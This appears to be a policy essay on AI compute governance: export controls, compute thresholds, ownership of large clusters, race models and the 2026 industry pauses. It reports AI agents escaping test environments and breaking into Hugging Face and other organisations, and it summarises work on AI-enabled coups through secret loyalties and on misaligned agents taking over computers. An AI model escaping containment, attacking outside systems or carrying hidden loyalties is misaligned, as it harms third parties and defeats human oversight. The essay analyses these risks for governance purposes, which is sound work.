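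Jensen Huang of Nvidia long argued that the controls were building up the company's Chinese competitors. He was right that they would increase demand for those competitors' chips, because Alibaba and Tencent now have to use Huawei's.

More demand for Huawei's chips does not remove the limits on their supply. Orders from Alibaba do not give SMIC better lithography machines or give CXMT working HBM. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, extra demand raises its prices and profits before it raises its output. Controls on chips therefore bring Huawei customers, while controls on equipment and memory limit how many it can serve. A government that restricted chips but allowed free sales of the equipment would help Huawei.

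China was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022. Its national chip investment fund dates from 2014, and its "Made in China 2025" plan, which set targets for domestic parts, dates from 2015. The controls added to that effort. They led private companies to support a policy that many had ignored, and the national fund's third round, in 2024, was its largest. The extra money could eventually allow China to overcome the limits on equipment and memory. Supporters of the controls reply that a lead of several years matters most if powerful AI arrives soon, as Amodei argued. If it takes until the 2040s, the case for the controls is much weaker.

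BIS has also tried to limit the spread of Huawei's chips. In May 2025 it warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American law, because the chips were probably made with American technology. The warning discourages customers outside China but has little force inside the country.

People also attribute China's open models to the export controls, because a developer without enough chips to serve users around the world can publish its weights and let others supply the hardware. This explanation is plausible, and it is consistent with Jin and colleagues' finding that research shifted towards efficiency after October 2022. But Meta published the weights of its Llama models when it had more GPUs than almost anyone. Newcomers in any country can use openness to win developers from established rivals, so Chinese companies would probably have released many of these models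 without the controls.

### Beijing's response

China has responded to the chip controls by restricting exports of minerals, where it has similar power over supply. It produces about 98 per cent of the world's primary gallium, which is used in radar and power chips, and it refines most rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on HBM, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

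Control of the minerals has given Beijing bargaining power. When the administration allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets. On 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS announced the Affiliates Rule, China introduced much wider rare-earth controls. These covered foreign products with as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare-earth content, closely copying the American claim to control goods made abroad. Within weeks each government agreed to suspend its new measure for a year.

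Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) attributes the American suspension to the trade negotiations. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but PRIA's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech* reports an extension to 10 January 2027. So within a few weeks BIS delayed one control that China had strongly opposed and issued another.

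The American government was divided over the timing. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule, and the strongest one available to China is restricting mineral exports. The United States and its allies are opening mines and refineries, but until these produce enough, each new chip control risks causing a mineral shortage for American manufacturers.

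## Who owns the largest machines, and what that means for oversight

Export controls work mainly through the companies that make, sell and rent chips. Other kinds of oversight have to work through companies too, because companies now own most of the world's AI computing power. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the AI supercomputer capacity in their data rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the public share fell below 20 per cent.

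In 2019 the leading machine for AI was Summit, a government computer at Oak Ridge with 27,648 Nvidia GPUs. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, used about $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 MW of power. Over those years, the speed of the best public machines grew 1.9 times a year, compared with 2.7 times for private ones. At those rates, if the best public and private machines had been equally fast in 2019, the best public machine would have been only an eighth as fast as the best private one by 2025.

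These shares are approximate, because the data cover only a small part of world capacity and many Chinese projects mix public and private money. Google discloses little about its own chips, so the private share may be higher. Epoch AI's newer count of chip owners shows the same concentration, with five companies holding over 70 per cent of leading AI chips at the end of 2025.

The two largest sites today, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, probably need about 850 MW each on average, if their chips are as efficient as those planned for Solstice. Companies are planning much larger sites. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) describes a 10-gigawatt campus in Pike County, Ohio, with the first capacity due in 2028. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own and run the site, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. Nvidia will be the only supplier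 of AI computing equipment and will guarantee part of the lease and power payments. To find out what OpenAI was training there, a regulator would have to ask OpenAI, because a landlord can see how much electricity the chips use but not what they compute.

### Company stakes in public machines

Companies also have a stake in the government's own computers. At Oak Ridge, AMD supplied nearly all the chips, networking and software for Lux and paid part of the cost, while the laboratory runs the machine for the Energy Department. Half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission. The Vanguard USA, citing the laboratory, reports that the other half will be available to AMD. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility describes this second half as paid access for public and private partners, and says AMD will use some of it for development and testing and offer some to others.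 Both accounts could be right if AMD buys the time and passes part of it on.

Other customers must buy at least 175,000 node-hours per six-month period, so the paid half has room for only five customers of that size at once, including AMD. TechRadar points out that a national laboratory's machine is now also a commercial cloud, with its chip supplier as a customer.

The terms for Equinox and Solstice are less clear. When the Department of Energy announced the two machines in October 2025, it promised "shared investments and shared computing power" but did not say how much of their time Nvidia or Oracle would get. Nine months later, Argonne was still asking outsiders how it should govern its planned centre and divide up access, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). It also wanted to hear from organisations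 that might fund, sponsor or reserve capacity at the centre.

Investors who put in $6 billion will want something in return, most likely reserved computing time. CASC (2026), a coalition of 112 American research computing organisations, asked Argonne to keep an affordable tier for academics and students, including those at smaller universities. It also proposed letting groups of small institutions reserve time together. It warned that private money might otherwise only increase what the largest users can do. CASC's members would benefit from such a system because they would help run it, but their worry is reasonable.

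The government has few other suppliers. All seven of the Energy Department's new machines use GPUs from AMD or Nvidia, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* counts 202 AMD-powered systems on the November list of 500. A laboratory that relies on one company for chips, software and money may struggle to demand safety tests of the models that company trains there.

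### Why regulators look at compute

Concentrated ownership also makes regulation easier. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues give four reasons why governments can regulate compute more easily than data or algorithms:

- Compute is detectable. A large training run needs thousands of chips and as much power as a town, which are hard to hide.
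- It is excludable. A government can keep chips from someone, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable. Regulators can count chips and operations.
- Few companies supply it. The most advanced chips depend on ASML's lithography machines, TSMC's factories and a handful of designers.

Export controls work mostly because computing hardware can be withheld from particular buyers and few companies supply it. Domestic AI laws rely more on the fact that computing power can be measured, and impose duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of operations. Few developers can afford runs of that size, so regulators can concentrate on them and leave most researchers alone.

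### Compute thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Other conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | 10²⁵ | The Commission can add models below the line, and developers can contest their status | Notify the Commission within two weeks; test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | Some duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a report before release; report critical incidents within 15 days; large companies also publish a safety framework |
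| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None on revenue | Tell the federal government about training plans, security measures and safety tests |

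The EU presumes that a model above its threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and could therefore cause harm on a large scale. California's law focuses on disclosure. Each company decides which risks are acceptable, but the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the developer's own published framework. Neither law requires developers to get government permission to train a model.

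President Trump revoked the federal order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024 that developers report quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. No federal threshold has replaced the order's. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. Court rulings or an act of Congress could remove the two state thresholds too.

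All these laws rely on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that neither the EU nor the United States has built an independent way to check those figures. Britain has not built one either, and its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the developers. A company could understate its compute or leave out a training run, and a regulator would probably need a whistleblower to find out.

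### Duties on cloud providers

Cloud companies could provide an independent check because they bill customers for chip use. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100-class chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total nears a legal threshold. The companies wouldn't have to look at customers' data or code.

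A customer could avoid the warning by splitting its work among several providers, unless the providers shared their records. The scheme would also miss companies such as Google that train on their own machines. For those companies, a regulator would need reports on the clusters themselves.

The 2023 order included both kinds of reporting. It required owners to report the size and location of any cluster with very fast internal links and a peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The order did not specify a number format, so whether Equinox would meet the threshold depends on which format is used. The machine would just meet it at the speed Nvidia gives for AI training, but at 16 bits it reaches about a quarter of that speed.

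The order also required the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained certain large models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the companies check foreign customers' identities too, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order. Ansari argues that the order showed such reporting to be workable. The order showed that officials could write the requirements, but cloud companies never operated under a final rule, so their ability to identify the right customers remains untested.

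The November 2026 export rule revives part of this idea, but only for foreign data centres. An American company can still rent chips in Virginia for a run of any size without the cloud provider having to tell the federal government.

### Whether training compute still indicates risk

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to be useful. Some of Epoch AI's estimates support her. Kimi K2 Thinking was trained with less than half the compute of the EU threshold but scored higher on Epoch's index than Grok 3, which is over every threshold in the table. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is over the EU threshold but below California's. California also counts any earlier training that a model builds on, so GPT-5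 might be over both.

In December 2023, EU lawmakers agreed on a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. At the central estimate of 2.8-fold algorithmic progress a year, a developer can now get the same result with about 4.5 × 10²³, or 1/22 of the threshold. A developer can also improve a model through distillation or through extra compute at inference, which is not included in any training threshold.

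The EU's fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers more models each year as training runs grow. Epoch AI had found over 30 models above it by June 2025. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. The Commission can change the threshold, but the law gives no formula for doing so. A higher threshold would exempt ordinary models but also miss more capable ones trained with little compute.

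In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Heim and Koessler would base any burdensome restrictions on tests of what a model can do. They also note that the companies with the most compute benefit from better algorithms too, so the largest runs are still likely to produce new dangerous abilities first.

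The reply works well for new abilities, but less well for known ones that spread to smaller models. Once a large model has shown it can attack a company network, a regulator also needs to know when smaller models can do the same, and a compute threshold gives no warning of that.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies with very large research budgets rather than particular models, so that a company could not escape its duties by making a strong model with less compute. California's revenue condition is a small step in this direction. But revenue is a poor substitute for research spending, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would escape the stricter duties.

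### Concentrated power

The concentration that helps a regulator could also give too much power to a few companies or to a government. Sastry and colleagues raised this danger themselves and advised governments to keep controls on compute narrow.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examined an extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to help them. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials to carry out orders, so even dictators have to keep enough of them loyal. If AI systems could do these jobs, a small group might no longer need anyone else's consent.

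They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone. Someone inside an AI company might give its systems a secret loyalty that would persist after an army or government adopted them. Or a small group might keep the strongest AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military computers.

Large machines matter most for the last of these. The cluster that trained a model can later run a great many copies of it, so the leaders of one company could direct more skilled work than most governments can. If the model could also do AI research, the company's lead might grow before anyone outside understood what the model could do.

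Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers and governments:

- write rules against helping with coups into model specifications, company policies and government contracts;
- train military AI to obey the law as well as its commanders, and buy it from several suppliers;
- have independent auditors look for secret loyalties, and protect models from tampering by insiders;
- share information about capabilities, and access to the strongest systems, with several bodies that can check one another, such as legislatures and courts;
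- avoid putting all advanced AI development into one national project unless other dangers make it necessary.

The argument depends on AI becoming reliable enough to replace most of the people a coup needs. Today's systems are far from able to run an army, and a group that controlled the computers would still depend on people for electricity, repairs and supplies. That could change quickly if AI speeds up its own development, but nobody knows whether it will. Some safeguards, such as independent audits and the use of several military suppliers, are worth adopting before this is known because they would also help against ordinary sabotage and corruption.

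Some of the safeguards conflict with national security policy. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take charge of advanced AI partly because a single guarded project would be harder for Chinese spies to penetrate. Giving more institutions access to the strongest systems creates more places to steal them from. But fewer outsiders could notice misuse in a single project, and a president could control what it kept secret. Congress and the courts could place staff with security clearances inside such a project from the start, which would reduce the danger of misuse while weakening security much less than wide access would.

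A cluster the size of Solstice would be hard to conceal, but a government can classify what it trains on a publicly known machine. El Capitan, for example, is publicly known but used for classified work. Detecting large computers therefore helps outsiders find possible training sites, but not learn what happens inside them.

### Who tests the models that governments train

Government machines can train models large enough to cross the legal thresholds. The times below assume 40 per cent of peak speed and the use of the whole machine:

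| Machine | Number format | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice (planned) | 16-bit | 28 hours | 12 days |
| Lux | 8-bit | 2 weeks | 5 months |
| LineShine | 16-bit | 26 days | 9 months |

Even Lux's minimum purchase of 175,000 node-hours is enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP at 8 bits. The Genesis Mission's half of the machine could do about 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. An equal split among its 297 projects would give each about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so few are likely to come near a threshold on Lux. Solstice would change this. The Energy Department says researchers will use it and Equinox to train new frontier and reasoning models for open science.

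The department's announcement of those machines does not mention outside evaluation of the models. OLCF's published terms for Lux cover price, scheduling and data security, but include no tests of the models customers train. The laboratory plans to add security controls for arms-related data. These would protect military information but would not show whether a model trained on it was safe.

The US Constitution generally prevents states from regulating federal activities without the consent of Congress, so state laws offer little help. The EU AI Act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, as well as models developed solely for scientific research. White House guidance from April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it, but the agencies can do the testing themselves and the guidance excludes national security systems. Congressional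 committees and inspectors general can investigate classified programmes, though they rarely have the staff or computers to test a large model.

China regulates public AI services more closely than state research. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must register it, and many must also complete a security assessment that largely covers political and other forbidden content. The rules, in force since August 2023, exempt research institutes that do not offer their models to the public. A supercomputing centre could therefore train a large model for internal use without registering it.

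The best-known AI models trained on LineShine predict forces between atoms and raise few of the concerns that apply to general-purpose systems. Much less is known about the military university's machines. Neither government has announced an outside evaluation of a general-purpose model trained on its own supercomputers. Chinese companies' models get more scrutiny because foreign institutes can download and test many of them, as British and American officials did with Kimi K3.

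Competition between the two countries has encouraged them to publish facts that make them look strong. China released LineShine's speed but not the name of the company that made its chips, and the United States announced Solstice before securing the money to build it. When he announced the partnership, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that "winning the AI race" required new kinds of partnership with industry.

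Governments have good reason to keep some test results secret, since a report on how well a model designs weapons could help a rival. But an evaluator can be independent without publishing its findings. Los Alamos and Livermore already review each other's assessments of nuclear warheads in secret, and the Energy Department could ask them to test each other's AI models the same way.

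## Whether a lead makes the race safer

People who want the United States to stay ahead of China often give safety as a reason. A country two years ahead can spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be first, while a country level with its rival would fall behind if it did the same. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* summarises a 2025 interview in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic made this case. He wanted to use export controls to keep a two-year lead over China and spend part of that time on safeguards. If the two countries were level at every stage, he said, nothing would stop either from pushing on.

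The opposing claim is that a country can gain such a lead only by hurrying, and that its rivals will then hurry too. Amodei accepts part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices more strongly when it leads, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Both effects can occur at once, so it matters which is larger.

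### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, put the problem into a small mathematical model. (A journal published it in 2016.) Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Three quantities describe a team:

- Capability is how good the team is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and a maximum, µ.
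- Safety, s, is how many precautions the team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It is also the chance that the team's AI, if it wins, works without a disaster.
- Enmity, e, is how much the team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so every precaution costs speed.

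Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − d. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − d to the follower. If it holds back, the leader's AI works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the follower. So the follower holds back as long as

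s × (1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d / e.

The leader therefore sets its safety at d / e, its lead divided by the level of enmity, or at 1 if d / e is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety to 0.2. Winning that way is worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). If enmity rises to 1 and the lead stays at 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

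In this formula, a bigger lead makes the leader safer, but a proportional rise in enmity cancels the benefit. If a government doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 in a way that also raises enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety stays at 0.4. Export controls could have this effect, since they slow Chinese developers but also anger the Chinese government.

The number of teams and what they know about one another also matter. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 2, where the largest possible gap in capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions:

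| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add danger because they make a close second more likely. But they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At µ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

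Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or anyone else's capability, because no team can then discover that a rival is just behind it. Full openness is not always the most dangerous case, though. With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when it also knows its rival's.

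### What the model leaves out

The model assigns capability at random, so no team can spend money to get ahead. It therefore covers the value of having a lead but leaves out the rush to obtain one, which is what critics of the race object to most. Teams also choose their level of safety only once, know exactly how dangerous their choices are, and can't sabotage one another or sign agreements. A real company that thinks the danger is imaginary would take fewer precautions than the formula predicts, even with a large lead.

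Every team in the model also has the same enmity, or aversion to losing. Armstrong and colleagues mention varying it as a possible refinement, and applying the follower's condition to each rival separately shows roughly what would happen. Suppose an American developer is 0.1 ahead of a domestic competitor whose enmity is 0.25, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese one whose enmity is 1. The developer could keep safety at 0.4 against the domestic competitor, but only at 0.3 against the Chinese one. If the domestic competitor's enmity were 0.5, the first limit would fall to 0.2, and the American rivalry would be the more dangerous one. A national lead over China doesn't help much if two American companies are close together and care a great deal about beating each other.

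*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, presents a later model that covers races of different lengths and includes penalties for teams caught cutting corners. When a race can be won quickly, teams that ignore safety tend to win, leaving everyone worse off. In a long race, some risk-taking can benefit society, so strict rules at every stage may do harm.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, models computing power directly, with teams dividing their spending on compute between performance and safety. When the teams were alike, more expensive compute made the race safer only if spending raised performance faster than it raised safety. A large enough subsidy to a single team could make disaster arbitrarily unlikely. This supports the case for a lead, but the subsidy has to be so large that the team no longer has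 to choose between speed and safety. The United States leads China by about seven months, and the gaps between its leading companies are much smaller.

### Who slowed down in 2026, and why

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models. It had earlier promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy is close to the leader's rule in the model, where precautions depend on the size of the lead. Anthropic's nearest competitors were American, so competition between American companies explains the change better than competition with China.

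The first large pauses came after accidents. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped training one of the models involved, according to Inc. Russia, and later announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what the company called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

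Between June and August, both companies' evidence about their own agents changed while their competitors stayed the same, so neither rivalry explains these pauses. The pauses count against a strict reading of the model, in which a company with a close rival takes few precautions whatever happens. But they lasted only weeks, and a company whose software attacks strangers has legal as well as moral reasons to stop.

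Competition between American companies made the decisions harder. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that the company makes such choices without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that they want shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind careless ones. Under these rules, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. They proposed measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and said OpenAI would publish its own progress on that measure.

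In the Armstrong model, publishing information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous because rivals learn how close they are. OpenAI, however, lacks information about its rivals' precautions. A company that can see its rival has stopped training can stop too. An auditor inside each company might provide that information, which published perplexity scores do not.

Inc. Russia reports that 1,178 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an appeal called "Pacing the Frontier". The appeal, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, urged Washington to support international work on ways to slow frontier AI if that became necessary. The signatories worked for competing companies and asked for an international mechanism, so they were probably responding to rivalry between companies as well as between countries.

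Amodei adopted the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought an extra year or two before models became that powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

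His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it.

The second step could violate antitrust law, because an agreement between competitors to slow down could count as collusion. Amodei said the companies needed an exemption. Altman replied that they could start without one, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). He also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. In the same post he said that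 OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run will be safe, before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable.

Amodei's plan responds to both rivalries. He blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom but insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States (*Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express). He would therefore keep restricting chips and protect American models from theft and distillation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about commercial incentives but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leading company has a business reason to want its competitors held to the same pace, even if its concern is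 sincere.

President Trump cited China in rejecting a slowdown, which he expected to cost the United States its lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes his remark to that effect from Reuters: "Whoever wins AI wins." Later in September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, objected to Amodei's essay for the opposite reason, calling its proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes the passage.

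### The November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. This makes the delay better evidence of voluntary restraint than the summer's pauses.

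Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of Anthropic's lead over China, and would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company. For this decision at least, Anthropic had more to lose by ignoring its domestic rivals than its Chinese ones. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) had similarly argued that, in the wider contest, American companies were racing towards AGI while Chinese strategy put long-term development first.

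Anthropic may still lose little. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a company could stop for six weeks and still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress over the next twelve months as it did last year. Investors did not seem worried either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have moved them.

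Anthropic also promised that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that AI might need six more generations of models once it starts to improve itself rapidly, so the waits would total 84 days. Anthropic describes the rule as a small first step and an experiment, so it is fairer to judge the rule by whether the company lengthens the wait.

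The promise about outside evaluators has also proved hard to keep in full. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that companies give evaluators some access, but less than employees have, to protect their intellectual property. He supports most of Amodei's proposals for legislation but thinks a company that races to the front to set an example also pushes others to race.

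### Whether a slowdown would lose the lead

Trump and Amodei both assume that time spent on safety shortens the US lead over China by the same amount. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that much of that time would not shorten the lead. It estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they could not learn from American models, which is close to the Institute for Progress's estimate. Besides distilling those models, followers can copy proven methods and buy, for much less, the training data and practice tasks that American companies paid a premium for months earlier. If the leader slows down, followers have less to copy, so they slow down somewhat too. The Armstrong model leaves out this effect because it assumes that each team's capability is independent of the others'.

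ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. The first is a limit on compute or on the use of AI in AI research, which would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Under the earlier estimate of the value of compute, American developers that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their seven-month lead. The second is a delay before release. If American companies held each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

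However, a release delay does less for safety, since the companies would keep training new models and using them internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release. A delay would help prevent misuse by the public, but not accidents like this one.

These estimates also depend on how much Chinese companies gain from following American ones, and there is little evidence on that. Anthropic says early signs suggest that new defences have cut the data distillers take by 90 to 99 per cent. If this lasts, the lead will grow and give American developers more room to slow down. But Chinese developers would then depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

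### Whether giving up regulation buys security

Opponents of AI regulation have used the Chinese threat to argue against domestic safety laws as well as against a slowdown. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned Congress that the country would otherwise lose to China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, leaves aside whether there is a race and asks whether dropping safety rules would make a country more secure if there were one. He says the reasoning needs three assumptions, and he rejects them all:

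- The extra speed has to produce a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread within months.
- Regulation has to slow companies down a great deal. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD.
- The lead has to be worth more to security than the protection the country gives up. He replies that weaker rules would make disinformation and cyberattacks easier in the near term, then help small groups to make biological weapons, and in the end encourage developers to deploy AGI that nobody can control.

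Abiri's evidence on the first point is weaker than it looks. He cites a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, but Stanford's AI Index took those figures from the Arena voting site, and percentages on Arena's scale mean little. Measured in time, the gap has been short but persistent. A short lead could still be very valuable if AI starts to improve itself quickly, because the leader would reach each new stage first.

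Abiri's second point depends on the kind of rule. Disclosure rules like California's take staff time but hardly delay a training run. A speed limit like the one Amodei proposes is meant to slow development, and the history of car emissions offers little evidence about its effects. Most of the laws that Congress considered blocking were much closer to California's, so Abiri is probably right that the country would gain little speed by giving them up.

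His third and best point is that safeguards on American models protect Americans first, since criminals and terrorists can use a model as easily as anyone. The protection is temporary, because open Chinese models will reach a similar level some months later, and American rules do not bind their developers. But those months give software companies time to use the stronger model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have a similar one.

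The best reply to Abiri comes from people who also want regulation. In the 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said the objection that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down is "absolutely correct". He proposed making the lead large enough to allow some caution. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic (Chhabra, 2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor in whether China closed the gap. If that is true, a lead can last longer than Abiri suggests.

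This reply weakens his claim that leads never last, but it doesn't justify deregulation. A government that can preserve its lead by withholding chips has less need to drop safety rules. The case for dropping them is strongest when the two sides are nearly level, a few weeks would decide the outcome, and the rules would cause a delay of that length. Nobody has shown that state disclosure laws meet these conditions.

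### Deterrence by sabotage

A larger lead might also frighten the country that is behind. The American educator Stefan Bauschard asks in *The Race to What?* (2026) how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, offer an answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a threatened country to sabotage its rival's project and want governments to build a system of deterrence on that expectation.

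Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. In their account, a government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence will try to disable the project, because waiting could be fatal. If the rival succeeds, it may be able to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. Each side knows that the other would try to disable its project, so neither has much to gain from an open bid for dominance.

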